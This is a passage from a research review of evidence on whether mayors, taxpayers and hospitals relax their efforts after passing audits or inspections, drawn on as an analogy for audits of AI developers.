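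The 2012 draft tests this by comparing municipalities that had no corrupt findings before an election with those that had none after it. If a clean report before an election made mayors feel free to misbehave, the first group should do worse at the next audit. The draft describes a significant increase in corruption among municipalities with clean reports, but its estimate is a decrease of 0.06 findings per report, which is indistinguishable from zero. Restricting the test to first-term mayors, who had the most reason to prove themselves, did not change the result.

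The estimates therefore do not support the claim that mayors slacken after passing an audit. That claim no longer appears in the abstract of the December 2012 version, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2012), or in the abstract of the published article. Both versions conclude that audit programmes need to be timely and sustained.

Results from successive audits do not support the claim either. Once the draft controls for each municipality's usual level of corruption, an unusually good or bad report does not predict the next one in either group. A very clean report therefore tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This is consistent with the reputation model, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

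Election results might provide better evidence for the model, because it predicts that voters will keep rewarding proven mayors. The draft reports these re-election rates:

| Corrupt findings per report | First election, pre-election group | First election, post-election group | Following election, pre-election group | Following election, post-election group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 40% | 44% | 20% |
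| Up to two | about 20% | 22% | 28% | 19% |
| More than two | 9% | 18% | 9% | 26% |

In the following election, four years later, incumbents in municipalities with a clean early report won re-election more than twice as often as those with a clean late report. The published article also finds higher re-election rates after timely audits. These municipalities were no less corrupt at the next audit, so Bobonis and colleagues conclude that audits help voters choose politicians who respond to incentives but remain corruptible.

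The first election fits the model less well. In the model, an audited mayor who has made the effort expected of a good mayor is always re-elected. In Puerto Rico, mayors whose clean reports came out before the election won re-election 39% of the time, about as often as those whose clean reports came out afterwards. The rates are low because they count mayors who did not run as not re-elected, but this does not explain why an early clean report brought no advantage. Voters did punish bad reports. Among mayors who ran again, each additional finding of corruption in a pre-election report reduced the chance of winning by about six percentage points.

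The advantage four years later is also hard to trace to an individual's reputation, because the rates for the following election describe whoever was mayor by then, possibly not the person who was audited. Better candidates may have come forward after a bad report. The draft finds that in the pre-election group, winners' previous household earnings, which it uses as a rough sign of competence, were higher where auditors had found more corruption.

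### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government created a comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União, in 2003, and soon afterwards the office began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. It drew 26 municipalities in the first round and later 60 at a time, from those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. By February 2015 it had done 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits.

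After each draw, the office sends 10 to 15 auditors for one to two weeks. They check a random selection of projects the municipality has run with federal money over the previous three or four years. The office publishes their report online and sends it to other federal authorities, which can investigate and take legal action.

Among municipalities drawn in the later lotteries, Avis and colleagues compared those that had been audited before with those that had not. Because chance had decided which had been audited, and both groups faced the same odds in the new draw, the comparison is close to the ideal test of whether an audit changes later conduct.

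Corruption was about 8% lower in municipalities with an earlier audit. An average municipality in the study receives 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and in a sample of reports the auditors found that 30% of the money they examined had been diverted. At that rate a municipality loses 4.5 million reais a year, so an 8% reduction saves 360,000. Avis and colleagues estimate the saving at 567,135 reais when they include the effect on other municipalities.

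Based on standard theory, they had not expected a lasting effect. If mayors know the odds of an audit, going through one should not change their later conduct, although voters may have replaced some of them. But Brazilian mayors could not know how many audit lotteries the government would hold in future. An audit may have persuaded them that another was more likely than they had thought, which is one way an audit can raise effort after it ends.

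Avis and colleagues consider four reasons why corruption might have fallen:

- Voters used the reports to remove corrupt mayors and keep honest ones.
- Mayors who now expected another audit worried more about losing the next election.
- They also worried more about prosecution and other costs that had nothing to do with elections.
- A different set of candidates decided to stand.

They then fitted a mathematical model of mayors and voters to the data to estimate how much each reason contributed to the 8% reduction. The fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of it, and the other three reasons together accounted for the rest. This fear had a basis, since an audit increased the likelihood of legal action by 20%.

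Unlike the 8%, this division depends on the model's assumptions. Avis and colleagues checked one assumption by having mayors in the model learn how severe the consequences of being caught are, instead of how likely they are to be caught, and got very similar results. Brazil's term limit also helps separate the motives, because mayors may serve only two consecutive terms and those in their second have no re-election to worry about. In the fitted model, a 10% increase in the probability of an audit reduces corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. The fear of losing an election cannot explain the reduction among second-term mayors.

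The estimates do not isolate the effect of passing an audit. The 8% is an average over all municipalities with an earlier audit, including those where auditors found serious corruption and prosecutors followed up. A mayor who has received a damning report has good reason to behave better, but one with a clean report may react differently, especially if he knows that the auditors overlooked something. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits, corruption changed only modestly, because some mayors would come to expect more audits and others fewer.

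They also tested whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, or had received less federal money to steal, and found no support for either explanation.

The audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. This matters for safety because neglecting a test or leaving a warning unread is more like mismanagement than theft. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied municipal officials after the same audits and did find an improvement in management that lasted four years, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. They were surprised to find no other short-run improvement, because the officials could face severe penalties.

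Mayors can also respond to an audit before it takes place. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen by lot, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Avis and colleagues report that Zamboni and Litschig found a fall of about 20% in the share of local purchasing with signs of waste or corruption. This experiment measured the effect of expecting an audit, which the early figures from Puerto Rico also mainly reflect. The comparison of municipalities with and without an earlier audit measures the effect that remains after an audit.

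### Why the two countries might differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Puerto Rico, the adjusted estimate was 10% fewer corrupt findings at the next audit, and in Brazil corruption was 8% lower. The Brazilian result is statistically convincing because it draws on a much larger programme. Puerto Rico has only 78 municipalities, so a lasting effect of 8% could easily go undetected there.

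The studies also measure different effects. In Brazil, the comparison group had not yet been audited under the programme. In Puerto Rico, both groups had been audited and differed only in when the reports came out. If the audits had deterred every Puerto Rican mayor equally for the next ten years, corruption would have fallen by the same amount in both groups, and the study would have found no lasting difference between them. Its result therefore reflects the added benefit of informing voters before an election and doesn't rule out a lasting benefit from the audits themselves. The Puerto Rican comparison would also largely miss the effect of fear of prosecution, the main influence in Brazil, because the comptroller refers misuse of funds to the Department of Justice both before and after elections.

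There may still be real differences between the countries. By 1987, Puerto Rico's comptroller had been working through the same list for decades, so a mayor who had just been audited learned little about the chance of another audit. Brazil's programme was new, and mayors there had much more to learn from an audit. If learning explains the lasting effect, that effect may weaken as the programme becomes familiar.

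The predictability of audits may also matter. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazilian mayors, unlike Puerto Rican ones, could not anticipate their audits. A mayor in Puerto Rico could work out roughly when the auditors would return and whether their report would come out before an election, and adjust his conduct.

Finally, Puerto Rico has no term limits for mayors, so one who has won voters' trust can rely on it for decades. A Brazilian mayor can be re-elected only once before having to step down. If mayors exploit a good reputation anywhere, they should therefore do so more in Puerto Rico.

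### Audits in neighbouring municipalities

An audit can also affect mayors who were not audited, and this effect went in opposite directions in Brazil and Puerto Rico. In Brazil, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the audit. Avis and colleagues found a smaller effect among mayors linked by party. Both Brazilian results are consistent with mayors learning about the risk of an audit from each other.

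In Puerto Rico, audits of neighbouring municipalities seem to have made mayors more corrupt. Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians’ Malfeasance*, extended the data to 2014 and looked at municipalities where two-thirds of the neighbours had a report due before the election. Corrupt findings there were 10% higher overall, 34% higher for the mayor or vice-mayor, and 51% higher for mayors and vice-mayors who had served more than one term. The abstract gives a single figure of 30%. A mayor's own pre-election audit still reduced corruption, as in the earlier study.

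Their explanation is that mayors care what other mayors think of them. If nine mayors in ten take bribes, the honest one stands out as unusually principled, and taking bribes carries little shame. If audits then lead several of the nine to stop, honesty earns less respect, while corruption is still too common to attract much shame. A mayor who had stayed honest partly for the respect now has less reason to do so. Where corruption is rare, audits should have the opposite effect, because a corrupt mayor would stand out even more as his neighbours improved. In the Puerto Rican sample, 64% of audits found corruption.

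The effect was concentrated among long-serving mayors, which supports this account. Audit findings affect their chances of re-election less, so their peers' opinion should matter relatively more to them. If voters comparing their own mayor with neighbouring mayors had caused the effect, it should not have been concentrated in this group.

The evidence is still provisional. In the abstract of a newer version, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2025) report an effect in the same direction but do not give its size. Bobonis's *Working Papers and Work in Progress* lists the paper as unpublished after a journal rejected it and invited a new submission.

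What mayors already knew may again explain the difference from Brazil. Puerto Rican mayors knew the order of audits, so they learned nothing new about their own risk of being audited when a neighboring municipality was audited. Any influence from that audit had to come through something else, such as the standards of their peers.

The effect on neighbours is also not a case of mayors slackening after passing an audit, because the mayors who became more corrupt were reacting to somebody else's audit. But it complicates the original comparison, because many municipalities in the post-election group would have had neighbours in the pre-election group, which may have raised their corruption around the election. The distortion is probably small, since a 10% increase on 1.6 findings per report is 0.16, compared with the actual rise of 0.57.

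## Taxpayers after an audit that finds nothing

The studies of mayors provide little evidence on how people react to passing, because they cover few clean reports or average over good and bad ones. Tax audits provide better evidence, because tax authorities examine thousands of people a year, pick some of them at random and record whether each one owed more tax. The same people file returns in later years, so researchers can follow those who passed separately from those who failed.

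The income reported on a tax return may differ from what the taxpayer earned. If reported income falls after an audit, the taxpayer may be hiding more income, may have stopped overpaying or may have had a bad year. A comparison with similar unaudited taxpayers accounts for bad years, but distinguishing the other two explanations would require a second audit, and second audits are rare.

The standard economic model of tax evasion predicts that an audit won't change later returns, for the same reason that standard theory predicted no lasting effect on Brazilian mayors. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) explains that any effect must come from something the model leaves out, such as uncertainty about the odds of an audit or resentment of the auditor.

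### The first British result

In *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, Gemmell and Ratto (2012) compared randomly audited British taxpayers with unaudited ones. Taxpayers whose returns the auditors accepted became less compliant afterwards, while those found to have underpaid became more compliant. According to Gemmell's summary of a talk on this work, some taxpayers reacted most clearly after the audit had ended and they knew the result.

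This looks like taxpayers complying less after they pass an audit, but the comparison has a flaw. Only the selection for audit was random, not who passed. The unaudited group includes both people who would have passed and people who would have failed, and the reported incomes of those two groups might have changed differently even without an audit.

Suppose that 60% of taxpayers would pass an audit and report the same income next year. The other 40% have left something out, some of them by mistake, and would report 10% more next year even without an audit. Average reported income in the unaudited group then rises by 4%. If audits have no effect, the people who pass will seem to fall 4 percentage points behind that group, and the people who fail will seem to gain 6 points on it.

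### Matched taxpayers in the United States

*Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) used a separate comparison group for each audit outcome. The researchers studied 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 returns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited, and drew the comparison groups from 6,922 people who had not been audited. The IRS aims ordinary audits like these at returns that look suspicious, so the researchers matched people on the IRS's risk score as well as on income and profits.

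| Result of the audit | Reported income one year later | Reported income three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax to pay | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| No extra tax to pay | 15% lower | 21% lower |

Each figure is relative to the matched taxpayers. For both groups combined, reported income was about 15% higher after one year, according to the published version by Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020).

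The 15% fall after a clean result is much less certain than the 64% rise after a bad one. With its margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 1% to about 30%. The matching also can't fully remove the flaw, because nobody knows which unaudited taxpayers would have passed. Two people can look identical on paper even if one has left out half of her income.

The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that taxpayers reported less because they had passed. Most audits were still open when the taxpayers filed their next returns, which means many reported less before they knew they had passed. Passing could explain the fall three years later, but it cannot have caused much of the fall in the first year.

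### Taxpayers who passed early and taxpayers who passed later

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) used far more British data. Between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09, the tax authority chose more than 53,000 returns at random and completed audits of about 35,000. The auditors accepted 53% of the audited returns as correct. Another 11% contained mistakes but no underpayment, and 36% understated the tax due.

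Advani and colleagues compared people who passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year. Chance decided when each person was audited. The researchers checked whether each person reported more tax than in the year before the audit. The table gives the change in the share of people who did, in percentage points.

| Result of the audit | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
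|---|---|---|---|
| Return correct | +1.2 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Mistake, no underpayment | +10.9 | +13.5 | +16.0 |
| Underpayment, no penalty | +17.4 | +13.3 | +11.9 |
| Underpayment and penalty | +18.0 | +17.1 | +12.8 |

People who passed did not react measurably. The figures in the first row have a margin of error of about four points. A general fall of 15% in reported income would probably have changed them by more than that, but a steep fall among a few people could go unnoticed. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) likewise conclude that only people who had made errors responded.

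In both studies, people report more after an audit finds something wrong, but the results differ on whether they report less after an audit finds nothing. On that question, the British evidence deserves more weight than the American matching study because it compares similar people without relying on a risk score to find them.

Italian evidence is closer to the British result. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021) compares self-employed people who had ordinary audits with similar unaudited taxpayers. An earlier version, *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, reports a lasting rise in declared income overall, but no rise among taxpayers whose income the auditors had not revised upward.

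### How long the improvement lasts

In Britain, the average random audit recovered £826 directly and brought in another £1,230 over the next five years because the people audited reported more. The effect was largest two years after the audited tax year and had almost disappeared by the eighth.

Advani and colleagues think that the improvement comes from what the tax authority learns. Once it has checked somebody's pension, the person cannot easily understate the pension next year. Business profits change so much that an old figure soon stops being useful. The data fit this account. The rise in reported pension income was still at about 80% of its peak six years later, but the rise in self-employment income had nearly disappeared after three. The account also explains why a clean result changes so little, since the authority has learned nothing that contradicts the taxpayer's own figures.

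Random audits in the United States produced a similar pattern. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) used four rounds of IRS audits, covering returns for 2006 to 2009, with about 15,000 taxpayers in each. Audited people later reported $1,109 more taxable income a year, a rise of 2.7%. Reported self-employment income rose by 7.5%, but reported wages rose by only 0.45%, since employers report wages to the IRS and leave little room for evasion. The rise in reported wages lasted, while the larger rise in self-employment income soon faded. In the published version, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) add that the effect wore off quickly among people with volatile incomes.

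These American figures are averages over everyone the IRS audited at random, so there could have been a fall among people who passed. Any such fall was too small to cancel the gains from the others.

### Audits by post

Beer, Erard and colleagues found a fall in reported tax, using a much larger and more recent set of American data. They studied about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. More than 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had one by post. They weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, then compared how reported tax changed in the two groups.

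People reported 42% more tax over the next two years after early face-to-face audits, which began before they had filed their next return, and about 21% more after late ones, which began afterward. Late postal audits had a similar effect, raising reported tax by 26% in the first year. After early postal audits, however, people reported 3% ($71) less tax in the first year and 6% ($127) less in the second. The pattern was similar for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013.

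Audit quality does not explain why early and late postal audits had different effects. Both are cheap and narrow, yet the late ones raised reported tax. A postal audit costs the IRS $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face one, and covers less. In a survey of people who had gone through a postal audit, most said they had never been audited. Beer and colleagues also tested whether early and late audits dealt with different issues, and rejected that explanation. They suspect a psychological cause but have not identified one.

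The results combine taxpayers who passed with taxpayers who failed, so they don't isolate the effect of passing. But they show that a real audit programme can lead some people to report slightly less than they would have without it.

### Missed evaders, overpayers and offended taxpayers

If reported income really does fall after a clean result, there are several possible reasons, and they have very different implications.

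Some of the people who passed were evaders whom the auditor had missed. They learn that the auditor is easy to fool and hide more next time. This case should worry safety auditors, because missing a problem then makes it worse. But missed evaders could explain the whole 15% fall in the American matching study only if they were numerous or cut their reported income drastically. If they were one in five of the people who passed, each would have had to cut reported income by at least half.

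Other people may have found out that they had been paying too much, since the American group with no extra tax to pay includes people whose bills the auditor reduced. They would correctly report less the next year, so the same drop would appear in the data even though their compliance had not fallen.

Honest people may also resent the suspicion. If they paid in full partly out of goodwill towards the tax authority, an audit could reduce that goodwill. This would fit the early timing of the fall, because resentment can begin when the letter arrives, whatever the audit later finds. If so, effort fell because people were audited, not because they passed.

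Advani and colleagues looked for signs that evaders whom audits had missed became bolder, and found none on average. But they studied taxpayers audited at random, while the IRS chose people whose returns looked suspicious. Those who passed the IRS audits may therefore have included more evaders who escaped detection, and more honest people with a reason to feel insulted. This difference could explain why the two studies' results differ, though nobody has tested it. The obvious test would be to audit the same people again, but Advani and colleagues had too few repeat audits to try it.

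### The bomb crater in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments provide another reason to expect a fall. Participants typically earn some money, decide how much of it to report for tax, and risk a random audit, with a fine if they have hidden any. Over several rounds, many of them become less honest just after an audit. This is usually called the bomb-crater effect (Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro, 2017, *The bomb-crater effect of tax audits*), after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb would not land in the same place.

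Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, describe two explanations for why people cheat after an audit. One is the gambler's fallacy. If the experimenter audits a random quarter of the participants in every round, someone who was just audited still has a 25% chance of being audited in the next round, but may believe they are safe. The other is loss repair, in which people who have just paid a fine cheat to win the money back.

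Experiments can separate the wish to recoup a fine from a mistake about the odds of another audit, because the two predict different behaviour. Somebody who passed an audit has no fine to recoup, so a drop in compliance after a clean result suggests a mistake about the odds. That mistake should also wear off over rounds without an audit, as the participant starts to feel that one is due. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) ran two experiments with different patterns of audits in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*. According to DeBacker and colleagues' summary, the result shows that participants mostly misjudged the odds.

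Kasper and Alm tested both explanations in a later experiment and found no strong effect of audits overall. But participants who had reported all of their income correctly were substantially less honest in the next round. Loss repair cannot explain this, since they had lost nothing. Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, because someone who has reported everything cannot report a larger share next time.

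Tax records rarely show such a drop. Advani and colleagues found none in Britain, even among people with clean audits, and they cite an experiment with real taxpayers instead of students that also saw no drop. Kasper and Rablen's *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) describes the field evidence as mostly positive and the laboratory evidence as weakly negative. The results probably differ partly because experimenters often tell participants the odds of an audit. Real taxpayers have to guess them, as Brazilian mayors did, and may raise their guess after an audit.

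Corporations are an exception. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American companies became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, and then sharply less so. They think the companies were responding strategically to the risk of another audit. If the IRS does stay away for a few years, the companies are judging that risk correctly, much like a firm that knows its next inspection is far off. The finding covers audited companies in general, not only those that passed, so it does not show that passing made them bolder. Even so, companies with tax departments resemble AI developers more closely than self-employed taxpayers do.

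### Where a safety audit differs

Tax law sets, at least in principle, the exact amount a person owes, and paying more than that helps almost no one except the treasury. Safety requirements usually set only a minimum. A developer that learns from an audit that it has been doing twice the required testing might cut back to the minimum and still comply fully. A taxpayer who stops overpaying is making a harmless correction, but the developer would be reducing its safety effort.

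The tax authority also keeps what it has learned and can check next year's return against it. A safety auditor can do the same only if it comes back or the developer keeps sending comparable information. Even then, last year's results may be a poor guide to a new AI model, just as last year's profits are a poor guide to this year's in a volatile business.

Finally, the tax auditor is the state, which can fine people and take them to court, and they cannot choose a more lenient auditor. Part of the rise after a bad result may depend on that power, as with the fear of prosecution among Brazilian mayors. A private auditor that finds a fault can withhold its approval, but the developer may have much less reason to change unless a regulator or an important customer acts on the finding.

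## Hospitals between accreditation surveys

A hospital with international accreditation knows that its next inspection is about three years away, and the accrediting body does not check on it in the meantime. Taxpayers, by contrast, rarely know when their next audit will come. If organisations relax after passing an inspection when the next one is distant, the effect should appear in these hospitals. They are also more similar to AI developers than taxpayers are, because their inspectors look at safety.

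Researchers have followed two hospitals in Abu Dhabi through this cycle month by month. Compliance with the standards rose before each hospital's first inspection. It seems to have slipped afterwards at one hospital, but it stayed well above its starting level at both for years. However, the researchers mostly counted paperwork, and they had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison.

### A known date and a long wait

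Joint Commission International (JCI) is the foreign affiliate of the Joint Commission, a not-for-profit body that accredits American hospitals. JCI had accredited 500 healthcare organisations by 2013, according to *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015).

A hospital that wants accreditation first compares its practice with JCI's standards. It sets up committees, writes the policies JCI requires, trains its staff and holds a mock inspection to find the remaining gaps. It must also submit a record of its compliance over the four months before JCI's visit. During the visit, called a survey, JCI's team watches the hospital at work, interviews people and reads patients' records. Accreditation is pass or fail, and a hospital gains nothing from JCI by exceeding the standards. Until the next survey, JCI neither visits nor asks for figures.

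### The accreditation life cycle

Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, turned this routine into a model with four phases:

- Initiation. The hospital adopts the standards and closes the first gaps, so compliance gradually improves.
- Presurvey. In the last three to six months, staff know that the survey is near and managers put money into preparing for it. Compliance climbs to its peak.
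- Post-accreditation slump. Compliance drops sharply as soon as the survey is over and then continues to decline.
- Stagnation. A few months later, compliance settles on an uneven plateau, lower than the peak but higher than before preparation began.

Devkaran and O'Farrell expect the slump after the survey because staff no longer feel its pressure and may return to tasks they had put off to prepare for it. They think the slump will last longer if the hospital loses its quality manager, or if it cared more about passing than improving.

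In the terms used for mayors and taxpayers, the model predicts a partial fade-out rather than slack after a pass, because compliance never falls below its starting level. Some of the decline might be harmless. A ward that neglected other duties to prepare for the survey, and then catches up on them, is working as hard as before but on different tasks.

### A private hospital before and after its first survey

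The 2014 study tested the model at a 150-bed private hospital, which JCI surveyed in December 2009. Every month from January 2009 to December 2012, physicians who did not know the purpose of the study checked a random sample of patient records. They reviewed 12,000 records and scored 23 measures of quality.

The method, interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the monthly figures before an event and another to the figures after it. The researcher looks for a jump between the two lines and a change in slope. The first line, extended forward, estimates what would have happened without the event. This estimate can replace a comparison group only if the old trend would have continued.

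Averaged over the 23 measures, compliance rose by 2.19 percentage points a month before the survey. The predicted slump afterward was a single drop of 3.95 points (margin of error 1.5 to 6.4), after which compliance stayed flat. The paper describes a further decline of 2.16 points a month, but that figure is the change in slope. The slope after the survey was 2.19 − 2.16 = 0.03 points a month, or about one point over three years. A decline of 2.16 points a month would have removed 78 points in that time.

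Even the single step is doubtful, because a straight line can rise above 100%, which is impossible for compliance. The table shows the published line for several measures over the twelve months before the survey.

| Measure | Start of 2009 | Rise per month | Line at the survey | Estimated drop | Line after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 measures | 75.4% | 2.19 | 102% | 3.95 | 98% |
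| Anaesthesia and sedation consent forms | 55.2% | 5.02 | 115% | 15.4 | 100% |
| Anaesthesia risks explained to patients | 67.2% | 3.75 | 112% | 12.8 | 99% |
| Anaesthesia care plans completed | 77.4% | 2.61 | 109% | 11.7 | 97% |

For the consent forms, the line climbs to an impossible 115%, and the drop of 15 points only brings it back to 100%. The true figure must have levelled off before the survey, and the calculation would count at least part of that levelling-off as a drop. The 100% ceiling also almost guarantees the change in slope that the model predicts, because no hospital could have kept improving at the old rate.

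There was probably some real decline, but the published estimates do not establish how large it was. Devkaran and O'Farrell describe an immediate fall in the graph of monthly results, and a later paper by their team gives an average of 93% for the three years after the survey, which is lower than the fitted line suggests.

The lasting gain is clearer. Compliance settled about 20 percentage points above its level at the start of 2009. The gap is smaller in the later paper's averages, 79.5% before the survey and 93% after it, because the pre-survey average includes months when compliance was already rising.

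Accreditation may not have caused the whole gain. The hospital was already preparing for it when the records begin, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Devkaran and O'Farrell report no major changes in the hospital's structure or management during the study, which rules out some other explanations, but a similar hospital without accreditation might also have improved. Devkaran worked in quality and patient safety for the group that owned the hospital.

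### Paperwork and harm to patients

The 2015 paper covers the same hospital, months and patient records, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds four measures, bringing the total to 27: two on how quickly the laboratory returned results, one on hospital-wide infections and one on patient falls.

Of the 27 measures, 13 were improving significantly before the survey. Seven got significantly worse immediately after it, and two got better. Eleven showed no significant effect of accreditation.

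Most of the 27 measures record whether staff completed a form or carried out a required step. These include consent forms, pain assessments, typed reports within 48 hours of an operation, and marking where a surgeon will cut. Only seven record outcomes, such as deaths, infections and falls.

The outcomes show little sign of change in either direction. The death rate did not change measurably, which Devkaran and O'Farrell think is because JCI's standards deal mainly with procedures. Infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, rose by 1.4 per 1,000 admissions after the survey. Devkaran and O'Farrell suggest that the hospital had become better at detecting MRSA. However, their 2014 paper found no significant change in MRSA at the same hospital in the same months, so the rise is weak evidence of either better detection or worse care. Reported medication errors fell slightly,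 but three months before the survey the hospital had started a separate project to reduce them, and staff may also have reported fewer of the errors they made.

An overall compliance score can hide such harms. In the 2015 graph, compliance holds at about 90%, but the graph averages 17 of the measures and leaves out deaths, infections, falls and medication errors. The 2014 score includes deaths but gives them the same weight as consent forms. If the patient death rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, that score would have fallen by 0.04 points.

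Better care is also hard to distinguish from better records. A pain recheck counts as done if the nurse filled in the form, even without looking at the patient, and as missed if the nurse did it but forgot to record it. Some of the rise before the survey may therefore have come from staff learning to document what they already did, and some of the drop from staff writing less down. A panel of clinical auditors, doctors and quality managers chose the measures, each of which had to match a JCI standard, so the results mainly reflect work that surveyors were going to examine.

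### Three surveys at a larger hospital

Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, followed a 650-bed public hospital for 96 months. JCI surveyed the hospital in 2008, 2011 and 2014, so the study can show whether the rise and fall repeat. The study again used 27 measures, mainly from electronic records.

| Period | Average compliance |
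|---|---|
| Before the first survey | 89.2% |
| After the first survey | 95.2% |
| After the second survey | 96.3% |
| After the third survey | 97.4% |

Compliance rose before the first survey, as the model predicts. Afterward, the upward slope flattened, but compliance did not drop. It dipped slightly after the second and third surveys, though neither dip was large enough to distinguish from chance. After the first survey, five individual measures fell significantly and six rose. Monthly compliance also varied less after each survey than before it.

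Devkaran and colleagues point out that if the hospital had let its standards slip after 2008, compliance should have climbed again before the 2011 and 2014 surveys. It didn't, which is evidence against the idea that hospitals make an effort only when an inspection is near.

One explanation is that routines from the first survey persisted, such as nurses filling in forms they had learned to use. The hospital's average compliance was also above 95%, which left little room for a visible rise or fall, especially on measures close to 100%.

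Both hospitals also collected their quality figures every month between surveys, so if staff had stopped completing forms, the hospital's own reports would have shown it long before JCI came back. Both kept the same quality programme leaders throughout, which, according to the life-cycle model, helps protect against a long slump. An organisation that audits itself less, or loses the people who prepared it for the audit, might behave differently.

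### Deaths while inspectors are in the building

American evidence avoids the problem of relying on paperwork by measuring deaths. The Joint Commission makes unannounced inspections of US hospitals every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans, for 1,984 hospitals inspected between 2008 and 2012. It compared deaths among patients admitted during inspection weeks with deaths among those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

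| Patients who died within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Surrounding weeks | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points |

There were 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks, so the adjusted difference across all hospitals amounts to about 290 fewer deaths, with a margin of error from about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The observed fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the differences from the shuffled dates.

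The patients were similar in both sets of weeks, and because the inspectors gave no warning, hospitals could not have prepared for that particular week. The most likely explanation is that staff behaved differently while inspectors were watching, though nobody knows exactly what they did. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study, that the improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors look at, such as hospital infections. The researchers suspect that staff were more alert.

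The effect disappeared within weeks of the inspectors leaving, even though patients' lives were at stake, whereas the forms in Abu Dhabi stayed complete for years. Extra alertness may fade faster than form-filling because it is tiring and leaves no routine behind. The study does not separate hospitals that passed from those that failed, so it does not measure the effect of passing.

The drop in patient deaths during inspections also suggests that inspectors see a hospital at its best even when they arrive unannounced. In *When hospital inspectors are in town fewer patients die study says*, Barnett told Fox News that a survey measures "the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops". *Patient mortality drops during inspections Joint Commission responds to study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as a survey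 week.

### Evidence from other hospitals

Earlier American research supports the life-cycle model. A Joint Commission summary describes a study using data from 1995 to 1997, when hospitals could still prepare for a full survey. According to the summary, compliance improved as an inspection approached, and the benefit started to diminish afterwards.

Trials of surprise visits suggest that hospitals do not let their standards slide much between announced surveys. If they did, inspectors who arrive without notice should find more faults. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that in a Danish trial, Ehlers and colleagues found unannounced surveys no better at detecting problems. Devkaran and colleagues cite an Australian study with a similar result. Either the hospitals had not slipped much, or those that expected a surprise visit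 had stayed ready for one. Australia has since made short-notice assessment compulsory for its hospitals.

Reviews of the research add little about the years between surveys. Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, found 14 usable studies, which were too different to pool. They considered the four interrupted time series studies the most reliable, and three of those are the Abu Dhabi papers. In the fourth, Al Shawan (2021) followed a Saudi university hospital for 57 months and found improvements in nine of 12 outcomes, including infections and pressure ulcers but not falls.

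Other research examines whether accredited hospitals are better, not whether they stay careful. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five did not, and none found harm overall. Good hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation or to score well in it, so some of the benefit could be a selection effect. Halasa and colleagues (2015) dealt with this better than most by comparing two accredited hospitals in Jordan with similar unaccredited ones over four years. Vuohijoki and colleagues report that accreditation reduced by 1.2 percentage points the share of patients who had to return to intensive care within a day.

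Belgian research comes closest to measuring effort directly, because it counts money and staff. Brouwers and colleagues (2022; figures also reported by Vuohijoki and colleagues) found that hospitals spent €879 per bed on their first accreditation and €223 on their second. The extra staff hired to run the process fell from 3.8 to 1.5 full-time posts per hospital. Most of the money went on consultants and infrastructure, which a hospital may not need to buy twice. Hospitals may also have learned how to comply, so the lower spending does not show that they had become less careful.

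## Factories after safety certificates and safety inspections

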